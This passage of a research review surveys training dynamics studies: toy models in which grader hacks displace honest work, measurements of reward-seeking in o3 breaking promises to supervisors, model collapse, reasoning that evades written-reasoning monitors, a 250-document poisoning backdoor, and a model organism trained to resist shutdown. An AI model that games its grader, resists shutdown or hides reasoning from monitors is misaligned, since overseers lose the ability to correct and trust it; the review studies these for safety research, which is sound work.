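| 10% | +1 | 80% |
| 10% | +0.5 | 31% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | −1 | 3.6% |
| 1% | +1 | 1.2% |
| 1% | +2 | 1.6% |

A behaviour with a g of 1 would take about 130 batches to go from 10% to half of all answers, and about 1,080 to go from 1% to half. A developer couldn't predict these times by looking only at which behaviours the reward favours. Knowing only which behaviours are common after SFT wouldn't be enough either, because the first four rows all start at the same level.

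Reflection also applied the idea to the reward itself. Expected reward rises at a rate of κησ, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so it stops rising when all the answers in a group score the same. With κη fitted on one completed run, the formula's predictions for individual reward components across 318 post-training runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based on the best score among several attempts before training, had a correlation of 0.46. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula explains about 62% of the variation in gains and the simpler forecast about 21%.

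The 318 runs are strong evidence that the equation can predict how much rewards change, which is rare for such a simple model, but they don't cover unwanted behaviours. Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether these would grow or decline under different reward functions. Reflection shows forecasts alongside observations but gives no correlation and describes no failures, so the error rate is unknown. It also used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary markdown and templated answers.

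The formula leaves 38% of the variation in reward gains unexplained, which could have many causes. The formula is also limited because g is unlikely to stay constant, since the spread of rewards changes as the model improves. In addition, it follows a behaviour under one reward, while real training combines many tasks. Reflection trained Beam on customer-service conversations in which it sometimes had to ask the simulated user for missing information. Afterwards the team noticed that the model was asking needless questions in other kinds of conversation, and it had to add two graders to suppress the habit. Measuring g in those other conversations would not have revealed that the customer-service training was encouraging the questions.

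### Rare behaviours and lucky starts

Rare behaviours are also a problem, because training can't reward an answer the model did not give. If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, a group of eight answers contains no instance of it 92% of the time. Reflection had this problem when it wanted Beam to abstain instead of guessing. Beam hardly ever abstained at first, so the team fine-tuned it on examples in which two-thirds of the answers were abstentions before starting to reward abstention.

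*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can even make a useful behavior less likely when that behavior is rare in the pretraining data. In its synthetic task, a key usually works, but after enough failures the model should switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining data was a switch, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were very rare in the data, reinforcement learning cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

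The hammer was the better choice in those situations, so an equation like Reflection's would predict slow growth in its use. But the model almost never tried it, while the key kept earning rewards. This is a toy result, and nobody has shown how often it happens in commercial training. It suggests that forecasts are least reliable for behaviours too rare to show up in the sampled answers, including some dangerous ones.

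The research group Geodesic used another small model to study how much depends on the starting point. Its policy has three possible actions. If action i has probability πᵢ and reward rᵢ, and the average reward is r̄, training changes the action's score in proportion to

πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and a third earns nothing, with starting probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so the first action's score rises by 0.15 and the second's by 0.10 for every unit of learning rate. The first action pulls further ahead with every step, even though both earn the same reward. Geodesic proves that the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's always grows in the continuous version of this model. If the two start out equal, chance decides which one pulls ahead, because training samples only a few actions at a time and sampling one more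 often early on can settle the outcome.

In a second version, one action is an honest attempt at a task and another is a hack that fools the grader. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the hack always works. Suppose 10% of answers are honest attempts, 1% are hacks, and the rest fail. The average reward is then 0.09. The score for honesty rises by 0.1 × 0.71, or 0.071, and the score for hacking by only 0.01 × 0.91, or 0.009, so the model learns to be honest first. Once nearly all answers are honest attempts, the average reward is close to 0.8. Only hacks now earn more than average, so with enough further training they replace honest attempts.

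The Qwen runs with 90% accurate hints look like a similar case. A model that copies nearly every hint will be right about 90% of the time, whereas the models trained without hints reached 99% on questions shown without one. Two runs ended up with the less accurate strategy of copying, presumably because copying earned reward before the model had learned the arithmetic. In Geodesic's model, longer training would eventually correct this. The Qwen runs stopped after 100 updates, so we don't know whether longer training would have corrected it there too.

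Geodesic also considers two motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start dominates, and the training curves look identical either way. The group says its toy models don't prove that any of this happens in language models.

### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

One such motive is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does it, even where its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one. A model can also earn high rewards by learning what works in each task, without thinking about a grader. The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* examines when training should favour one of these over the other.

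The essay's model sorts all attempts at a task into two kinds. With probability p, the model reasons about the reward, and its expected reward is then s. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the task, with an expected reward of l. The average reward is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

At first p is tiny. Training increases p as long as s is larger than l, but it also improves both skills, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. Because p is tiny, the local habits get almost all the practice. Both skills have the same upper limit, so if the local habits reach it while p is still small, thinking about the grader no longer helps and p stops growing.

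Adding more tasks can change the outcome because what is learned in one task can transfer to others. Suppose that reasoning about the grader in one task gives every other task a tenth of the benefit, while local habits do not transfer at all. With 100 tasks, the push towards reward-seeking in each task is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as strong as with a single task. Given enough tasks, reward-seeking becomes common before local habits do.

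The number of tasks at which this happens is the critical diversity, D. It is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and in simulations the relation is roughly a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. In other words,

D ≈ C·p₀^(−k)

where p₀ is the starting probability and C and k are positive constants. If k were one half, for example, a model that started out 100 times less likely to think about its grader would need 10 times as many tasks before reward-seeking won.

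The slopes were similar in simulations where the tasks differed and transfer between two tasks depended on how alike they were. However, the author rescaled the distances between tasks to make the results comparable, so the absolute numbers of tasks mean little, and developers can't use the law to work out how many tasks are safe.

The direction of the law depends on two assumptions: that reward-seeking helps on average, and that it transfers at least as well as local skill. The author admits that other assumptions are unrealistic, such as treating every attempt as purely one kind or the other and letting neither skill help the other. In practice, a model that can work out what a grader will reward still has to be able to write the code. If local skill also improved reward-seeking attempts, the author expects that reward-seeking would become dominant more easily. One reader objected that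 the model should account for how hard each skill is to learn. Reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it only works on top of local skill, but it could be the easier way to do well everywhere if it transfers very well.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalises such arguments. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on reinforcement learning of real models. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, when total compute is held fixed. Without that condition, a larger set of tasks could have an effect simply by making training longer. Checking that the pressures add up to the observed change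 supports the accounting, but testing the prediction about diversity requires runs that differ only in how varied their tasks are.

### What changed during the training of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

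Reward-seeking and good intentions usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that ignores its grader should not break the promise more often just because it believes the grader rewards finishing the task.

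| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much material about honesty made the model more honest in general. The gap between the copies is more informative than the absolute rates because both sets of documents covered the same subjects.

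Later versions might simply be better at absorbing documents and acting on them. The researchers tested this in 14 coding evaluations, using harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. Better absorption should have affected both kinds of disagreement, so this control makes the result much more convincing.

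The rise in reward-seeking is consistent with selection models, which predict that any strategy that earns extra reward will become more common. It does not test the law about diversity, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run and did not vary the range of tasks. The later versions had more training, which alone could explain the rise. Without an estimate of the critical diversity for o3, the law is also compatible with reward-seeking levelling off, because local habits would catch up in a run with few tasks.

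Reward-seeking is also defined differently in the toy model and in the measurement. *Physics of RL* counts attempts in which the model reasons about reward. Højmark and colleagues measure how much changing the model's beliefs about its grader changes its behavior, whether or not it writes about the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their written reasoning but acted to please it in 39% to 42% of cases, so a count based on written reasoning would have been too low.

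Reward-seeking can also grow without a wider range of tasks. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests through other training. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Flaws in the grader may thus matter as much as diversity, and the toy law leaves them out.

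None of the other real runs compares narrow training with broad training. Soubki and colleagues used the same kinds of arithmetic question in every hint condition, and Reflection used its 318 runs to forecast reward gains. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this more directly by fine-tuning a language model until it reasons about reward fairly often, then training copies on larger and smaller sets of tasks. If the law is right, copies trained on more tasks should need less of the initial fine-tuning before reward-seeking takes over. The essay recommends starting with such artificial cases, arguing that existing training runs are too complicated to check the assumptions one by one.

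## When did the artificial set-up itself produce the result?

An artificial experiment is easier to interpret than a commercial training run, but sometimes the result comes from the way researchers built it. In three cases, changing one thing in the set-up was enough to expose the problem. Early theory about models trained on their own output assumed that developers throw away their old data. A test of whether models can reason without writing out the steps used only invented facts, and every model failed it. Researchers expressed the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, although the number of poisoned documents turned out to matter far more.

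### Models trained on their own output

Language models write a growing amount of the text on the web, and developers train new models on web text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) argued that this loop causes "model collapse". Models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later generations produce a narrow range of outputs that hardly resemble it. The paper calls the process inevitable, even under almost ideal conditions.

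The theory uses two toy models. In one, a program draws a sample of words, counts how often each word occurs, and uses those frequencies as the probabilities for the next sample. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once absent, it can never return. The process is a Markov chain, and it ends when every word in the sample is the same.

In the other, a program fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to a set of n numbers, draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It is slightly too low on average, because a sample's own mean fits the sample better than the true mean does:

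E[new variance] = ((n − 1)/n) × old variance

With 100 numbers per round, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for a corrected estimate of the variance, which divides by n − 1 and is unbiased. The expected variance then stays constant from round to round, yet they prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because the random errors multiply. If a variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, its average doesn't change, but one rise and one fall leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of it. With 100 numbers per round, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. The fitted mean also drifts away from the true one, because nothing corrects its errors.

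In a language test, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text generated by the one before. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 34 after training on the real articles. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, the damage was minor, though these models were also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

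The 10% result points to a weak assumption in the theory. The general formula lets each new dataset mix original data, the previous dataset and the new model's output. For both toy models, however, Shumailov and colleagues set the proportions so that each round uses data from a single step, and the original data disappears after the first fit. They state this assumption and advise developers to preserve access to original data. But collapse is inevitable only under this assumption, and developers have no obvious reason to delete old data.

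### What changes if the old data stays

Suppose the program keeps every number and fits each curve to all of them. In round t, the newest 100 numbers make up 1/t of the data. Their sampling error therefore moves the fitted mean only 1/t as far as it would if they had replaced the rest, and adds only 1/t² as much to its expected squared error. Over any number of rounds, the total can't exceed

(σ²/100)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (σ²/100)(π²/6) ≈ 0.016σ²

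where σ² is the true variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that the expected variance of the fitted curve falls short of the true variance by exactly this squared error. It therefore stays above 98% of the original, however long the loop runs. If later rounds are larger or smaller than the first, the guarantee is 1 − 2/n, where n is the number of real values at the start. For 100 values that is again 98%.

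The same sum had already appeared in Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which studied linear regression. Each model there learns to predict a number from d inputs, using T new examples per round with noise of variance σ². If new data replaces old, the expected test error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the old data stays, the factor n becomes 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.645. Keeping data also gives later models more examples, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a control in which the dataset grows equally fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error in this control still grows without limit, though slowly.

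| Data for each new model | Error after 10 rounds, as a multiple of the first model's | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

They then trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, generated a new dataset of the same size from each model, and trained the next model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself generated.) The table gives the loss on test stories. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's own token probabilities, and lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly.

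| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, old data kept | Round 4, old data replaced | Round 4, replaced with a growing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | Not tested |
| Llama-2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not tested |
| Llama-2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| Llama-2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

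Replacing the data made every model worse, while keeping it and adding to it made every model slightly better. In one image experiment, however, with networks trained on photographs of faces, keeping the old data greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, as in the regression, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated pictures.

Even a model as simple as the bell curve can therefore predict the direction of the effect on language models, both when the original data are kept and when they are removed. But someone has to try both. Rerunning the loop with the first 100 numbers left in the sample takes a few seconds and would have shown that collapse depends on removing them.

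### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about model collapse, partly because they use the term to mean different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature and defined collapse as error that grows without limit. Turgeman and Tirer define it as the fitted curve failing to converge on the true one. If developers keep all their data but add only generated text, the error stays small but never disappears, which is collapse by Turgeman and Tirer's definition but not by Gerstgrasser and colleagues'.

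Convergence requires new real data, but not much of it. For each round, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of all the data so far. The curve converges exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. With batches of equal size, the batch in round t is about 1/t of the data, and the sum of 1/t is infinite, so any constant share of real data is enough, even 1%, but a share that shrinks as 1/√t is too small. Convergence doesn't depend on knowing which items are real. But the fitted mean converges more slowly once generated data makes up over half of each batch, so filtering out generated text can still help in practice.

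Other papers differ on how much collapse depends on the set-up. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the regression result by showing that collapse is certain when new data replaces old and almost surely does not happen when all the data is kept. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. By contrast, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted even with a mixture of real and generated data. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting generated text in training data, treats collapse as established for images, code and language.

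Sampling temperature may explain some of the disagreement. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports a test in which old data accumulated, using a small recurrent network. At temperature 1, the loss rose by about 0.0001 per generation, which is close to harmless, but at 0.7 it rose about 90 times as fast.

The bell curve can reproduce this too. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 means raising the curve's density to the power 1/0.7 and rescaling it, which multiplies the variance by 0.7. If the program keeps all its data, the newest batch in round t is 1/t of the total, so the overall variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.3/t. Ignoring sampling error, about 28% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and it keeps falling towards zero. In this toy model, keeping the old data prevents collapse only if the program samples at temperature 1.

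It is less clear whether language models behave the same way. In the TinyStories runs at temperature 0.3, keeping the old data prevented any visible harm over four rounds. But most theory of collapse assumes faithful sampling, while people who publish generated text often sample differently and choose which outputs to publish. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their language experiment narrowed the data in a way that their bell-curve experiment did not.

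### Two invented facts

Developers can monitor a model's reasoning when the model writes it out, but a monitor may miss conclusions the model reaches without writing anything. A simple test of whether a model can reason this way is a question that requires two facts, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The model has to connect the song to John Lennon, and Lennon to Yoko Ono. But a correct answer is weak evidence, because the model may have read a sentence that links the song directly to Ono.

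Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by using invented facts, for the same reason that memorization researchers use them. They made up 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and phrased each question and answer in 30 ways. To teach the models to combine facts, they fine-tuned them on 450 of the chains, using both the separate facts and the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243 chains, they trained the models only on the separate facts and used the combined questions as the test.

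Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the separate facts and usually answered the test questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they could not, they did no better than chance. The two open models also assigned about the same probability to the right answer as to an answer to some other question, so they had not learned to combine the facts even weakly.

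Balesni and colleagues then looked for a mechanical cause. A transformer processes its layers in order, so it can't combine two facts if it stores the second one in an earlier layer than the first. They forced Llama to store the facts in the right order by training different layers on each fact, but accuracy did not improve. Storage order could not have explained the whole failure anyway, since about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. They also trained the model to represent the intermediate person internally, but that did not help either.

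Further experiments by the same team show that language models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning. From the earlier results alone, a safety researcher might have concluded that they can't, which would have been good news for monitoring.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance |
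| Both invented, given in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% |

The last row comes from 17 small datasets that connect invented people to real things. For example, Llama learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so perfect combination would give about 65% accuracy on the combined questions. Llama reached 20%, nearly a third of that. Since no document connected Nadia to Scala's creator, the model must have combined the facts itself.

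It is uncertain why models don't combine two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns "Hay" as an output when it reads about Russ's marriage and as an input when it reads about Hay's birthplace, and that the two representations don't match. Pretraining may give a model a more usable representation of Scala. But the team says that a difference between natural and invented facts doesn't fully explain why a model can combine one of each. In preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of paraphrases didn't explain it either. The invented fact came first in all 17 datasets, so the experiment didn't test whether a real fact followed by an invented one would work equally well.

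Other evidence suggests that the ability exists but is weak and depends on scale. Allen-Zhu tested base models on questions that require finding a person's birth year through someone else born in the same year. Most models scored close to random guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the facts. A researcher who tested only smaller models would have reported that transformers can't do this.

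Balesni and colleagues warn that a model can answer questions about real facts without combining them, because it may have memorized the combined answer or seen both facts together. Failures on invented facts can also mislead, because nothing in ordinary pretraining resembles a few hundred people who appear only in template sentences. In their view, two-fact questions may also be a poor model of the reasoning that matters for safety. A model planning to exploit a flaw in its grader might have the relevant facts in its prompt, where combining them seems easier. They recommend testing monitors on whole tasks instead.

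Replacing one invented ingredient with a natural one raised accuracy from chance to 20%, so the artificial material partly caused the original failure. If a result survives such a replacement, the artificial material probably didn't cause it. The same-document experiment is an even easier check because it uses the same invented people and changes only how the training text arranges them.

### A share of the data or a number of documents?

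Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to teach it an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour is a backdoor if it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In pretraining experiments, the attacker usually controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 work.

Larger models normally train on more text, so they are harder to poison if an attacker has to plant a fixed share of the training documents, but not if a fixed number is enough. In the second case, the larger body of text also gives the attacker more places to plant documents. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given share was always the same number of documents, and they could not tell which mattered.

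In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random. The planted behaviour, which was harmless in itself, was to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

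The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the team did not observe it working with 100. The table compares these numbers with the document counts implied by a fixed share of 0.1%, using the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | Documents that were enough | Their actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
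| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | About 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor was about equally strong and appeared at a similar stage of training. "Near-constant" is still a fairly loose description, because the team tried only three numbers of poisoned examples. The minimum number needed could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing which runs succeeded. If the backdoor had required a fixed share of the training data, the minimum would have differed by a factor of more than 20.

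Smaller experiments had similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned, this time teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the percentage. However, packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. When they increased the clean data in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined success.

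Bigger models may resist dilution because they learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight families. They tested three kinds of unwanted behaviour: answering harmful requests, political bias, and a coding backdoor. Larger models generally learned more of the behaviour from the same data. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for the backdoor. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less affected. With that family excluded, the trend was significant for all three behaviours by the end of training.

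Every dataset in that experiment had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned in the runs that tested poisoning. A share of 1% was always 50 examples, so the results can't show whether the share or the number matters. They do show the effect of model size when both stay the same. In a longer version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on the poisoned share, though they tested no share below 0.5%. They suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, but add that safety training may also be easier to remove from them.

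The two sets of results are consistent if extra clean text slightly weakens poisoning and extra parameters strengthen it. The Hubble experiments on memorization found some such dilution. In their main comparison, Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together, as developers do, so the near-constant number of poisoned documents could reflect two opposing effects that roughly cancel. These effects might not cancel in a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text, although halving or doubling the text made little difference in the two smaller models.

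One small model would have been enough to find the mistake about shares. A researcher can keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and double the clean text, which halves the poisoned share. If the backdoor's strength depends on that share, this should weaken it as much as removing half of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the usual text were a version of this check, and the result at 600 million parameters also held at 13 billion.

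The finding covers simple behaviours that researchers can measure in a base model, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviours would require more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples were distributed. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

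## Do simple behaviours planted in real models predict alignment training?

Souly and colleagues planted an artificial behaviour, a gibberish backdoor, in a real language model, so their experiment falls between a toy generative model and a commercial training run. The main doubt about such experiments is their construct validity, because learning to put answers in boxes, for example, may have little in common with learning to be honest.

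Planted behaviours have often predicted the direction of an effect in alignment training, but they have predicted its size less well. They can also mislead when a real trait is linked to other things the model has learned and the planted behaviour is not.

### Boxes around answers

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran the broadest test in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took lessons learned in one of these three areas and tried them in another. A model organism here is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unusual or unwanted behaviour, usually to see whether safety tests detect it.

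The first lesson came from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* project, which found that a behaviour can generalise better if the training text also gives the reason for it. To test this with a trivial behaviour, de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 short mathematics problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. They then asked the model about gifts, food, technical faults and other non-mathematical topics, and counted how often it boxed its answers. In other versions of the training data, each solution began with an extra sentence.

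| Sentence before each training solution | Non-mathematical answers with a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training on the boxed text itself | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| The model always puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| Other fillers | 21.5–24.7% |

The explanation seemed to be that a model tends to box its answer after writing that it boxes its answers. It does so even when training skips the box itself, and inserting that statement into an untrained model's reply also makes a box more likely.

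The neutral sentence mentions no boxes but still produces most of the effect. The stated reason adds 84 percentage points compared with no sentence, 32 compared with the neutral sentence, and 73 compared with the weakest filler. Someone who had run only the first two rows would have attributed all 84 points to the reason.

De la Fuente and Conmy say they cannot explain the 62.5%, though they suspect that the sentence encourages the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Any fixed opening might also become a cue, since a box always followed it in training. But a box followed every filler, and the fillers' results differ by a factor of nearly three. The content of the reason clearly matters, though the size of its effect depends on which control it is compared with.

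### Animal welfare and self-preservation

The other two behaviours were closer to what developers care about. For animal welfare, GPT-4.1 answered everyday questions that involve animals, rewrote the answers to emphasise the moral reasons, and then made a "stripped" version that gives practical reasons instead. When the question is about a harmless spider, all three versions advise moving it outdoors, but the rewritten answer mentions that spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the stripped one mentions the mess.

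Qwen3.5-4B models trained on answers that gave moral reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts than the model without this training or one trained on answers with the reasons removed. The models trained with moral reasons still answered coding questions normally.

For self-preservation, the training answers argued against shutting the model down. In 36 simulated test conversations of up to eight turns, the model trained on the most explicit reasons resisted shutdown most. In one conversation, it played a university help desk during a system migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

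These results point in the same direction as the boxing experiment, but they are weaker evidence that reasons help. A box can stay in an answer when the sentence explaining it is removed, but stripping out moral reasons about animals also removed much of the concern for animals that the judge scored. The stripped self-preservation answers have the opposite problem because, as de la Fuente and Conmy point out, they still recommend keeping the system running and still give reasons. That comparison is therefore between stronger and weaker arguments for the same thing.

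### When another model writes the training text

Earlier work on model organisms found that SFT on text from a different model can damage a model's abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with the same two behaviours, keeping the prompts and first drafts fixed and changing only which model rewrote the reasoning.

Before training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions. After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet-5, it scored 57% to 60%. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% for animal welfare and 69% for self-preservation. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little damage as its own, so a stronger teacher does not necessarily do more harm. The drop in score tended to be larger when the text was less probable under the student model. However, the damage did not show up clearly on the broader MMLU test, and the model's own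 rewrites generally planted the behaviour less firmly.

The next step was real alignment training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before alignment fine-tuning, training the model on synthetic documents about the principles it should follow. In one case, the principles were a philosophy of impermanence, intended to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy focused on the fine-tuning stage, in which Qwen3-32B trains on about 10,000 answers written by Claude Opus. They measure misbehaviour as the average rate of murder and exfiltration in simulated scenarios.

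They also tried "replay", which adds about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated, ordinary instructions.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers, following the same principles | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers mixed with replay | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, replay afterwards | 71% | 41% |

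The small models correctly predicted the direction of the effect. The model lost 22 points, while the small models lost 12 to 17, though the training data also differed. Part of the model's loss came from answers that never reached a conclusion, but it also did worse on the questions it finished.

A control supports the proposed cause. When Sonnet wrote the replay answers to the same prompts, the GPQA score stayed at 39%, compared with 72% for Qwen's own answers. The control was a single training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. This is one of the better examples of a planted behaviour suggesting a remedy that then worked in alignment training, although the idea began elsewhere.

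The last row of the table shows how easily the good behaviour goes away. The same kind of replay data that is harmless when mixed in from the start undoes the alignment training when it comes later. (That row comes from a separate series of runs, so only the direction is reliable.)

De la Fuente and Conmy examined this "wash-out" more directly by taking two finished models from the midtraining project and training both on harmless data. At its worst point, the model with only alignment fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement over the untrained model, while the one that was also midtrained lost 39%. Each figure comes from one run. GPQA scores recovered meanwhile, so a developer tracking only the model's abilities would have thought the extra training was going well. As with the safety wrappers in the counting experiments, good behaviour immediately after training is weak evidence of how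 long it will last.

### Inoculation, from Spanish to reward hacking

Researchers have studied the remedy called inoculation prompting in cases ranging from very artificial traits to fairly realistic training. They ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leave the request out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When they inoculated the training prompts by adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new prompts in English, still often in capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model used Spanish about 60% of the time without inoculation, and never when the Spanish half was inoculated.

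Their explanation is that the model can already predict Spanish from the instruction, so training changes its general behaviour less. If so, a prompt that draws out more of the unwanted behaviour before training should protect better.

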